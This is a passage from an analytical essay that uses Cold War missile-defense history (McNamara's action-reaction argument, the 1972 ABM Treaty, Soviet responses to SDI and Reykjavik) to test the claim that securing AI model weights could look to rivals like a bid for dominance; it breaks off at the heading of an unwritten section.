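# Missile defense as a precedent for reading AI lab security as a bid for dominance

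## Why would anyone fear a shield?

A missile defense is a system of radars and interceptors built to destroy incoming missiles before they reach their targets. It does no harm to a country that does not attack, yet nuclear-armed states have often treated a rival's missile defense as a threat. The United States and the Soviet Union were worried enough to limit their own defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. People have since applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build the most advanced AI models work hard to stop thieves from copying them, and a rival government might come to see a well-guarded AI lab as preparation for dominance, just as Cold War planners saw the other side's interceptors. Whether the missile precedent supports that reading depends on how the original argument works.

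### Two states and a shield

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have nuclear missiles on land and on submarines. A considers a first strike, an attack meant to destroy B's nuclear forces before B can use them. Even if the attack destroyed most of them, B could still use its submarines at sea and the few missiles A missed to destroy A's largest cities. B therefore has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and inflict unacceptable damage in return. A knows this and does not attack, and B holds back for the same reason.

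American policy in the 1960s rested on this idea. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as Secretary of Defense, said that the United States had to be able to inflict such damage "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". He defined "first-strike capability" narrowly, as the ability to eliminate the other side's means of retaliating rather than just the ability to shoot first, which any nuclear state has. By his figures, the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would have destroyed over a third of its people and half of its industry. A Soviet attack could have destroyed four in five of those weapons and still left enough to do that damage, provided the rest reached their targets.

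If A builds interceptors, they are close to useless against B's whole arsenal, because B can fire far more missiles than A can stop. But if A strikes first, its interceptors face only B's surviving missiles, fired by a country whose command posts and communications are in ruins. Strategists call this small, poorly coordinated counterattack ragged retaliation. A shield that fails against hundreds of missiles might stop most of a few dozen. Whether it would depends on the numbers on each side, but B can no longer be sure that its retaliation would get through.

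Destroying B's missiles on the ground and intercepting them in flight both reduce the harm B's nuclear forces can do, which strategists call damage limitation. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget, McNamara wrote that it works "by both offensive and defensive means". This is why B's planners count A's interceptors together with A's missiles. McNamara thought Soviet planners did something similar, since they seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans viewed theirs. He also calculated that a very cautious Soviet planner might expect one possible Soviet missile force of the early 1970s to kill less than 10 percent of the American population after an American pre-emptive strike. That could still mean close to 20 million deaths. It is unclear whether any American president would have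 considered such a loss tolerable, but a Soviet planner whose job was to assume the worst might not have wanted to rely on it to deter an attack.

The shield can cause trouble even if nobody in A wants a war. If A's leaders believe that war is imminent, a strike that limits the damage starts to look prudent. B's leaders can follow this reasoning too, and it gives them a motive to fire before they lose their missiles. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) places concern about this situation at the core of the official American and Soviet idea of strategic stability, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate. Trenin's *Strategic Stability in the Changing World* (2019) recounts that in 1990 the two governments defined strategic stability as the absence of incentives to launch a first nuclear strike. A common definition among specialists, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring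 Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, adds the absence of incentives to build up nuclear forces. A's shield gives B both incentives, because B can restore its confidence either by launching sooner or by building more weapons.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described the general problem. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Jervis contrasted states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without giving anyone but criminals a reason to mind. States seldom have such a harmless option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any rival's coast and isolate its colonies, whatever the British government intended.

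A rival can't simply work out what a state wants from what it buys, partly because wants change. A government content with the status quo cannot bind its successors, who will inherit the equipment. Peaceful and aggressive states also often buy the same things. Criminals as well as policemen wear bulletproof vests, in Jervis's example, and Hitler built a line of forts just as France did. Although forts cannot invade anyone, Germany's mattered to its eastern neighbors because they limited what France could do on those countries' behalf. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once fortifications kept the French army out of Germany, the countries of Central Europe would begin to rethink their foreign policies. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 similarly depended on air defenses that covered the battlefield.

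The owner of a shield has trouble seeing why others fear it. Jervis quoted a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, the Western military alliance. Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation complaining about the treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues, and Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear. If we know that we threaten nobody, and assume that everyone else knows it too, we will take any objection to our defenses as proof of bad intent. When two states both reason this way, each will mistake the other's alarm for guilt.

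Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether anyone can tell equipment for attack from equipment for defense. The second factor matters more here. If the equipment can be told apart, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. Peaceful states can recognize one another by what they buy, an aggressor gives warning when it starts to arm for attack, and governments can agree to ban the weapons that attackers need. But if the equipment looks the same, a state that only wants to be left alone acquires the same arsenal as one bent on conquest. In Jervis's worst case, attackers also have the advantage, and he thought Europe before 1914 bore more than a passing resemblance to this.

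Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, was less hopeful about what a visible difference between offensive and defensive equipment can achieve. He argued that when defense has the advantage, every state has reason to adopt defensive equipment, whatever its motives, so reassuring a rival becomes difficult. A state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if the two kinds of equipment are distinct and neither attack nor defense has the advantage.

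Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual labels for offensive and defensive weapons. "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense," Jervis wrote. Each side's cities are hostages for its good behavior, so a state that protects its own cities can threaten others without fearing retaliation. Missiles useful only for retaliating against cities become the defensive weapons. Whether an interceptor is offensive or defensive can also depend on its location. Jervis noted that some supporters of arms control opposed ABM sites that would protect cities but favored sites that would protect fields of land-based missiles. Protecting the missiles preserves a state's ability to retaliate, whereas protecting its cities lets it escape retaliation.

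### What an AI lab is guarding

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter from the American research institute, describes the weights as encoding everything a model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

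A copy of a model's weights is as good as the original because it is the same list of numbers. A spy who steals the plans of a jet engine still has to build the engine, which may take years and may fail. With weights, the difficult and expensive part is already done. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and use it in ways its developer would never have allowed. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, stolen weights could give a malicious actor the use of the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The security chief of the AI company Anthropic told VentureBeat that he probably spent almost half his time protecting "that one file". The measures that protect weights, from locked server rooms and encryption to background checks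 on staff, are called weight security.

The remaining obstacle for someone who steals a model's weights is getting the chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that few companies can make processors capable of running the most advanced models, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centers. A small group might therefore struggle to run a stolen model at any scale, but a major power with its own data centers would have much less trouble.

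RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* calls a model "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models that existed when it was developed. A frontier lead is the time a rival needs to match the capabilities of the leading developer's best model. If a developer finishes a model in January and a rival independently produces its equal in October, the lead is nine months. If the rival instead steals the weights in February, its lag on that model shrinks to the time it takes to carry out the theft and get the copy running, though the developer may still be ahead on its next model.

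The value of a nine-month lead depends on the speed of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They write that even a tenfold speedup could condense a decade of development into a year. At that rate, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but it explains why they expect superpowers to refuse to accept a large disadvantage in AI, and why a government might care about a gap that would hardly matter in shipbuilding.

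### The comparison

A missile shield protects an attacker from retaliation, so a rival can no longer rely on its own missiles getting through. Securing AI model weights has a similar effect, since it protects the leader from pursuers who had relied on being able to copy whatever it built.

A shield is alarming because of the power its owner holds. B would worry much less about A's interceptors if A had no missiles of its own. Likewise, weight security at a company far behind the frontier threatens nobody. Rivals fear a leader that stays ahead long enough to turn its lead into weapons or economic power they cannot match. Jervis described this possibility for states in general. If a state becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than most others, its security "provides a base from which it can exploit others", and those others then have little they can threaten in order to restrain it.

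The natural objection, which is Acheson's, is that an AI lab's weights are its property, and securing them against theft is no more than putting bars on its windows. I think any version of the comparison has to take this seriously, since labs have good reasons to secure their weights that have nothing to do with dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want security strong enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They disagree with Acheson about security that could keep out a superpower, which they expect to raise the risk of escalation. They hold that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, a claim they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival may struggle to tell a lab that fears terrorists from one that intends to stay ahead permanently, because many of the security measures are the same.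 If Montgomery is right, a precaution that every developer has reason to take will reveal little about anyone's motives.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who call a shield threatening may mean that a rival sees a threat, that the rival is right to see one, or that the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. Each claim can be true while the others are false.

The best evidence of what leaders perceived is what they said in private and what they spent money on. Public protest is weaker evidence, since a government can profess alarm to win a concession. A theory of what rivals ought to fear also does not establish that they fear it. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defenses were destabilizing. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes Kosygin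 as "bemused".

Whether a threat is real is a technical question that sincere people can get wrong. In the 1960s American intelligence could not tell what the Tallinn system, a Soviet defensive network, was for. According to a State Department history, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, cited the early estimates as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to fully develop Nike-X, an American anti-ballistic missile system. Further intelligence showed that the Tallinn system was weak and posed no major threat to America's ability to retaliate.

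The claim about responses is the hardest to establish, because it requires a judgment about what the rival would have done had nobody built the shield. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records McNamara's prediction that the Soviets would answer a heavy American ABM system by adding enough offensive weapons to cancel its advantage. Both countries would then have spent a great deal and been no safer. But Jervis pointed out that a state can neutralize a rival's pursuit of a first-strike capability by spending much smaller sums on protecting its own retaliatory forces, for instance by relying on missile submarines, which do not threaten the other side's submarines. This response still costs money, but it gives neither side a stronger reason to shoot first. A government shut out of a leading lab's weights would face a similar choice between funding its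 own research and funding sabotage, and it matters a good deal which it chooses.

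## Why did the ABM Treaty limit defenses?

The United States had to respond to a Soviet missile defense before it built its own. By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building six interceptor complexes around Moscow, each with 16 launchers. In a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, McNamara estimated that all 96 launchers could be working by 1970 or 1971. American intelligence thought the system could defend Moscow against a small attack but not a very heavy one. Analysts still disagreed about whether the separate Tallinn network was meant to stop missiles or only bombers.

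McNamara did not wait for them to settle the question before telling Johnson that the United States had to plan as if the Soviets would have missile defenses around their major cities by the early 1970s. The Pentagon had already spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other means of getting missiles past defenses. It was also speeding up two new missiles, the submarine-launched Poseidon and the land-based Minuteman III, as a hedge against threats that included a full-scale Soviet missile defense.

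At a meeting with Johnson and the Joint Chiefs on 6 December 1966, McNamara dismissed the Soviet defenses as "not worth a damn" and admitted that the United States had overreacted to them, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966). This is some of the best evidence from the period that states respond to a rival's defenses, because the United States paid for an expensive response to defenses that its own defense secretary thought barely worked.

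### The action-reaction argument

The main question in Austin was whether to deploy Nike-X. The Joint Chiefs wanted to start with a defense of 25 cities, which McNamara priced at $9.9 billion. A heavier version covering 50 cities would cost $19.4 billion, and he expected either to end up costing 50 to 100 percent more.

McNamara argued against both by calculating how the Soviet Union could offset them. If the United States had no missile defense in 1976, he estimated, Soviet retaliation after an American first strike would kill 80 million Americans. The 50-city defense, along with fallout shelters and better defenses against bombers, would cut that to 5 million. But McNamara expected Soviet leaders to restore their deterrent by adding missiles. In his model, adding 200 mobile land-based missiles against the lighter defense, or 650 against the heavier, would bring American deaths most of the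 way back to 80 million.

Estimated American deaths in a nuclear war in 1976, in millions:

| American defense | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| 25 cities, after Soviet response | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| 50 cities, after Soviet response | 75 | 70 |

The United States would then have to expand both its shield and its missile force, and the Soviets would have to respond again. McNamara told Johnson to expect two decades of this, costing each side $30 billion to $40 billion and leaving neither better off. The death estimates are less exact than they look. McNamara noted that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack would change them considerably. They also leave out deaths from firestorms and disease.

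McNamara's cost estimates also favored the offense less than the argument might suggest. If Soviet leaders thought that the ability to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could restore it by spending $1 for every $4 the United States spent on its shield. To be able to kill 44 million, they would have to spend as much as the United States, and to be able to kill 66 million, about $1.67 for every American dollar. In Austin, McNamara said they would want to get back to something like 80 million. At that level, adding missiles would no longer be cheaper than building the shield, so the argument depended on how determined the Soviets were.

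General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet reaction. He said that building more missiles would take Soviet resources from other things, and that Soviet planners would be gravely uncertain about which missiles would get through. Early in 1967 the Joint Chiefs repeated that Soviet plans for offensive missiles did not depend so directly on the American decision. McNamara found it "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react, and cited an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate that they would have to.

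Wheeler also thought a shield would show that the United States was not "first-strike minded". Yet in the same presentation he worried that the Soviet build-up could reduce America's own first-strike capability, which might not have reassured a Soviet official who read the notes.

The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that the science advisers who met with Johnson all opposed a heavy ABM system. George Kistiakowsky argued that deterrence was designed to prevent a nuclear war, whereas deploying an ABM system amounted to preparing for one. Jerome Wiesner, who had spent much of his career on air and missile defenses, expected each side to overcompensate for the other's defenses, so that a war would kill more people than if neither side had built them. Herbert York conceded that defenses would put fewer lives at risk if they were the last move in the arms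 race, but he was certain that more moves would follow.

### Several warheads on one missile

The United States responded to the Moscow system partly with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that ride on one missile and separate to hit different targets. A defender needs at least one interceptor for each warhead, so putting three warheads on a missile can triple the interceptors the defender needs without the attacker adding any silos or submarines. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, told Johnson in Austin that $2.5 million spent on offense could force the Soviets to spend $80 million on defense. McNamara pointed out that this was exactly his argument against Nike-X.

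The United States also had reasons for MIRVs besides Soviet defenses. McNamara feared that the Soviets would put six accurate warheads on each of their largest missiles and use them against Minuteman silos. In his worst case, only 90 of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack in 1974, so he wanted more warheads at sea. The Air Force wanted MIRVs to cover more targets, including Soviet missile silos, without buying more missiles. If the Moscow system had been the only reason for MIRVs, the program should have lost its purpose once intelligence showed that Tallinn was weak and the two countries agreed to limit ABMs. But Minuteman III entered service in 1970, and deployment continued after the treaty.

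MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys. A missile with several accurate warheads might destroy several silos, each holding a missile with several warheads of its own. So when one side adds MIRVs to get past the other's missile defenses, it can also threaten the other's ability to retaliate, even if those defenses never work.

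### Glassboro

Johnson wanted to try for an agreement before building a missile defense. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, quotes Johnson's budget message of January 1967, which postponed deployment, proposed talks with the Soviet Union and set aside about $375 million in case the talks failed. Five months later, at Glassboro, Johnson and McNamara tried to persuade Alexei Kosygin to agree to limits on missile defenses.

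*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* (Read, 1967) describes the exchanges. Kosygin told Johnson that the trouble came from offensive weapons, which had grown "beyond reason", not from ABMs. At lunch he asked McNamara what mankind could hope to gain if the two countries banned ABMs but kept building other weapons. (In the American text he calls these "defensive" weapons, apparently a slip for "offensive".) He complained of a "commercial approach" to the problem, and that afternoon he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Johnson insisted that he wanted to limit both kinds. Two days later Kosygin again objected that the American proposals covered only defenses, and he saw little hope for disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

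Kosygin defended missile shields in general and did not protest that an American one would threaten his country. The Americans were the ones who called shields dangerous. This complicates using the episode as evidence that rivals fear a shield. McNamara predicted how Soviet planners would feel by assuming that they reasoned as he did, which some of his colleagues doubted. Katzenbach (1966), in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Katzenbach to the President's Special Assistant*, thought that Soviet leaders "tend to think in defensive terms".

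But Kosygin may not have been stating a settled Soviet view. In an August 1967 letter published by the National Security Archive, the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, described a talk with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin indicated that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, and that opponents of an agreement used technical arguments a diplomat could not dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military. Dobrynin also thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, since the large audience at lunch had inhibited him.

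### The San Francisco speech

On 18 September 1967, McNamara argued against a heavy missile defense in a public speech in San Francisco. Halperin, who had served under him in the Pentagon, counts fourteen pages on the arms race before the speech reaches the ABM. McNamara then announced that the United States would build a thin system against China, soon named Sentinel. The University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* shows that he insisted an agreement with the Soviet Union remained just as urgent. Halperin calls the speech the most puzzling event in the story of the decision.

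The two halves of the speech do not strictly contradict each other, because the action-reaction argument is much weaker against a country that cannot afford to react. McNamara expected China to have few long-range missiles before the mid-1970s, and he thought the United States could keep ahead of them at modest cost. He estimated that a thin system would cut American deaths in an attack by 75 Chinese missiles from 10 million to 1 million, and might prevent all deaths if China had only 25.

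Yet few of Johnson's advisers thought the United States needed a shield against China. Wiesner pointed out that forty large bombs could kill at least 150 million Chinese, which ought to deter any government. Kistiakowsky thought China could get around the system by launching missiles from submarines or setting off a bomb at sea. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow (1967) saw "no reason for panic" about China, even though McNamara had already drafted the speech. McNamara himself had called the decision on a thin system "marginal" in January.

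Domestic politics explains much of the rest. An earlier draft of McNamara's memorandum, which Wheeler read out in Austin, opposed deployment for any purpose. Johnson repeatedly asked for a middle course, McNamara offered the thin system as a fallback, and a later draft recommended it. Congress had already voted about $168 million in production funds that the administration had not requested. McNamara estimated that 40 percent of its members would strongly support an ABM and 25 percent would oppose one. He also admitted that it was hard to defend a policy that seemed to deny Americans protection while the Soviet Union spent heavily to protect its own people. With an election due in 1968, a system aimed at China let Johnson deploy a defense without accepting the case for a large one.

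McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, warned that a partial defense would not stay partial, because cities left out would demand the same protection. McNamara was blunter in January, saying, "once you start you are pregnant." Soviet planners also had reason to doubt the label. McNamara estimated that if the United States struck first, the thin system would reduce American deaths from Soviet retaliation from 80 million to 65 million, though he thought the Soviets could cheaply cancel this reduction.

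The announcement does not seem to have hurt the chances of negotiation. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), written that December, mentions no official or unofficial Soviet reaction implying that it had made talks harder. Sentinel met more opposition at home. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and according to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in *America's Cold Warrior*, New Jersey residents did not want launchers that would make their neighborhoods targets. In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile fields.

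### What the treaty allowed

The State Department recounts that the two governments were about to announce formal talks in August 1968 when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks began in November 1969, and the two sides soon swapped the positions they had taken at Glassboro, with Soviet negotiators proposing to limit ABMs alone and the Nixon administration insisting on limits on offensive missiles as well. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The National Security Archive quotes Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger telling Congress that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". This followed from the action-reaction argument, which held that one side's defenses would lead the other to build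 more missiles.

The treaty banned nationwide missile defenses. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of land-based missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Two hundred interceptors could not stop a large retaliatory strike, and a site in a missile field would help protect a country's ability to retaliate. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not form a wider shield. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, since neither country had begun a second. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States chose Grand Forks, North Dakota, which it shut down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

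Other provisions were meant to stop either country from preparing a nationwide shield and then completing it quickly. The treaty banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Such systems could not be confined to a permitted site, and mobile ones would be hard to count in satellite photographs. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because large radars take years to build and an inland network could guide interceptors over the whole country. The treaty also banned giving air-defense missiles the ability to intercept long-range ballistic missiles, to prevent the kind of confusion that Tallinn had caused.

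Neither government would have inspectors on the other's soil, so each relied on its own satellites and other sensors. The treaty banned interfering with them or deliberately hindering verification through concealment. Without these bans, each side might have had to build weapons to overcome defenses it feared the other was hiding, as the Americans had done in the 1960s. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

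### Objections to the treaty

Critics pointed out that offensive arsenals kept growing. According to Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, the Soviet Union later exceeded 1,000 missiles with multiple warheads, a limit that American officials had considered intolerable in 1974. By 1990 each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads under the counting rules of the arms reduction treaty they signed in 1991. Defenders of the ABM Treaty replied that the arsenals would have grown even faster if each side had faced nationwide missile defenses, and that the interim agreement had frozen launchers but did not limit warheads. This is reasonable, although nobody can observe how the arsenals would have grown without the treaty.

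The Soviet build-up before the treaty fits poorly with the simplest version of McNamara's argument. Time's *The ABM* reported that the Soviet Union had tripled its land-based missiles in little more than two years, while the United States had no working shield. The Soviets could have been catching up with America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles rather than responding to plans for Nike-X. A shield can give a rival a reason to build more missiles, but the rival may have other reasons to build them even without a shield.

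The critics also doubted that Moscow had accepted mutual vulnerability. Soviet leaders might have signed because they feared losing a race against American technology, or because they wanted to save money for offensive missiles. They kept the Moscow system and continued to spend heavily on air defense, which fits McNamara's view that they had an "almost theological desire" to protect their capital. One reply is that the two sides did not have to share a theory to sign the treaty. If the Soviets gave up a national missile defense because they feared an American one, that is evidence that they saw it as a threat, whatever they thought of McNamara's reasoning. The treaty is much weaker evidence of what they feared if they mainly wanted to save money.

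Others thought it immoral for a government to choose to leave its people undefended. Wheeler had told Johnson that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, popularized the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the policy. He thought a government should care more about keeping its own citizens alive than about being able to kill the other side's.

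McNamara argued that a shield would save few lives once the Soviets had responded to it. His own table only partly supports this. If the Soviets responded to the 50-city defense and then struck first, the defense would still reduce American deaths from 100 million to 75 million, a gain that is hard to call trivial. But the estimate covers only one round of an arms race that he expected to last two decades. It also assumes that a war happens, so it cannot show whether the shield would have made one more likely.

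## How did the Soviet Union respond to the Strategic Defense Initiative?

On 23 March 1983, more than ten years after the ABM Treaty was signed, President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), became better known as Star Wars. Much of its early work went into lasers and other beam weapons, some of them intended to fire from orbit.

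Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied within days in the newspaper *Pravda*. According to American ambassador Hartman's summary, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1983), Andropov charged that the United States wanted missile defenses to gain a first-strike capability, which would leave Soviet forces unable to retaliate. McNamara had made the same argument about missile defenses to Kosygin at Glassboro, without success.

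According to *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017), two other American programs made the charge credible in Moscow, where they and SDI looked like parts of a single plan. The United States had been modernizing its strategic forces since the late 1970s, and Soviet officials thought the new weapons would be much better at destroying their missiles on the ground. The United States was also about to deploy missiles in Europe, including the Pershing II, that could hit Soviet territory at very short notice. Soviet officials took these seriously enough to design the next version of Moscow's missile defense to intercept up to 35 Pershing IIs.

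American intelligence analysts applied the same argument about ragged retaliation to Soviet defenses. In an estimate that Podvig quotes, they doubted that Soviet leaders would trust their defenses against a full American attack, but expected those leaders to see "considerable value in reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack".

Andropov made his accusation in public, but the papers of Vitalii Kataev, which Podvig studied, suggest that the Soviet government was at first much calmer in private. Kataev was a missile engineer who became a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, and he kept copies of official documents and notes on meetings. The commission that oversaw the arms industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983 without devoting a meeting to anything connected with Reagan's plan. That August the Soviet Union proposed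 a ban on space weapons and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but Podvig traces both steps mainly to earlier efforts. SDI did not formally exist until 1984, and before then nobody in Moscow realized how large it would be.

### Weapons that could fire at the ground

Soviet officials disliked the name SDI and spoke instead of "space-strike weapons". *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) argues that historians have missed what they meant by this. A laser that can burn through a rising missile might also hit something on the ground, with almost no warning. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March, wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon that could carry out a first strike almost instantly.

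Some Americans had reached a similar conclusion. In 1985 two analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that orbiting lasers powerful enough for missile defense could set cities on fire within minutes. Physicists who briefed the State Department the following March thought lasers were a poor way to start fires and would not work against missile silos, though they might blind people over a large area. Since nuclear weapons would do far more damage, the physicists saw no reason for the United States to use SDI this way. Reagan told Gorbachev much the same, but Gorbachev had already written that each side judges a weapon by its capabilities, not by what the other side says it is for.

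Westwick's evidence makes SDI a less straightforward precedent. If Soviet leaders partly feared SDI as a new way to attack them, their reaction cannot show how a rival would regard a purely defensive system. Their reaction does fit Jervis's point about equipment that could serve for either attack or defense.

### Copying the American program

The Soviet government asked a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov whether SDI could work. The commission concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely to be in place before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to be skeptical, having spent much of the 1970s on Terra-3, a program to shoot down warheads with lasers. The government ended it in 1978 because the lasers were not good enough. Velikhov also led a group of scientists who worked with American colleagues and published their doubts about SDI.

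Soviet design bureaus and arms ministries were more enthusiastic, because an American program gave them an argument for funding their own. They had just made this argument for Kontakt, a rocket that a MiG-31 fighter would launch at satellites. The government approved it two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon. Velikhov's skepticism did not stop them, and internal reports recommending further research on beam weapons may have helped their case. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had used the Soviet Tallinn system in much the same way.

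On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large programs. D-20 covered defenses on the ground. Its core was the new A-135 missile defense for Moscow, and it also included Sambo, a system that would protect missile silos by firing metal rods at warheads just above the silos. SK-1000 covered space. It included research on beam weapons for intercepting missiles, as well as work on several anti-satellite weapons. One of these, Naryad-V, would launch from the ground on a converted long-range missile. Another, Kamin, would place mines in orbit.

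Podvig calls this the symmetric response because the Soviet Union set out to develop the same kinds of technology as the United States. The goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a shield, but the decision did not commit anyone to deploy one. Most of the projects predated the decision. The ministry in charge of SK-1000 put nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite program into it, even the Mir space station, probably to make their funding more secure.

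Podvig found that worries about strategic stability played essentially no part in the industry's planning. Some political and military leaders did have such worries, but they had no alternative to offer. The United States was also debating whether to stop observing the limits in SALT II, a 1979 treaty on offensive weapons, so arms control seemed to be collapsing anyway. In 1985 the industry's wish for work influenced Soviet plans at least as much as the calculation of what was needed to restore the deterrent, which is how McNamara's action-reaction argument explains such plans.

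The government kept all this secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’* reported that Velikhov told journalists in Moscow in December 1985 that his country was "not getting involved in any adventures" like SDI. He promised countermeasures that would be twice as cost-effective. These did not become Soviet policy until more than a year later.

### A laser station that fell into the Pacific

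The space program's showpiece was Skif, a 1976 plan for an orbiting laser that would destroy satellites. By 1984 it had produced no hardware, because Soviet engineers had no laser suitable for space. The July 1985 decision nevertheless called for a launch as early as 1986, which left time only for a mock-up, Skif-DM. Industry leaders wanted to prove they could build large space systems, and the flight would also be the first for their new heavy rocket, Energiya.

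When the launch of Skif-DM slipped to 1987, engineers added a radar, a low-power laser and targets for the spacecraft to release and track. Skif-DM weighed 80 tons and was 37 meters long, too big for the rocket's nose cone, so the engineers strapped it to the side. Air & Space's *Soviet Star Wars* says that by the time of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviets were closer than the Americans to fielding a weapon in space. Skif-DM was close to launch, but its laser could not have destroyed a satellite.

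By early 1987 Gorbachev was trying to persuade the United States not to test weapons in space, so a Soviet test would have been embarrassing. In February officials canceled the tracking experiments and one that would have imitated a working laser. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May the rocket worked, but a guidance fault left the spacecraft upside down when it fired its engines, and it fell into the South Pacific. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved the Soviet Union from a major diplomatic setback. All work on the next Skif spacecraft had stopped by September.

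### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* presents four internal papers that Soviet officials drafted before the meeting.

The longest document describes SDI, combined with growing offensive forces, as a means of gaining a first-strike capability "without the fear of retaliation". It does not predict a perfect shield. It cites a Soviet study which found that by 2010–2020 an American system might in theory stop about 99 percent of warheads, before allowing for Soviet countermeasures. Such a system would let through about 100 of 10,000 warheads, but only a handful if a first strike had left the Soviet Union with a few hundred.

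They judged the two countries about equal in ground-based defenses but put the Soviet Union four to five years behind in research on space-based ones. American computers, sensors and optics were better. They also admitted that intelligence about some American weapons might be exaggerated. They expected no full-scale defense in space until after 2010.

Gorbachev proposed to halve strategic weapons and remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, and during that time the United States would test SDI's space weapons only in laboratories. The drafters had listed their reasons for wanting this delay, which were to slow the Americans down and give the Soviet Union time to catch up and develop countermeasures. So the Soviet demand was an attempt both to protect deterrence and to do better in the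 arms race.

Reagan had offered to share the technology but would not accept the laboratory limit, and the summit ended without an agreement. According to working notes from a Politburo meeting two days later (1986), Gorbachev said the Americans were wrong to think SDI could give them military superiority, because they did not know how the Soviet Union would respond. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, told the meeting that whoever dominated space could strike first. Gorbachev also warned that others wanted to draw the Soviet Union into a competition over SDI.

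### Cheaper ways to defeat a shield

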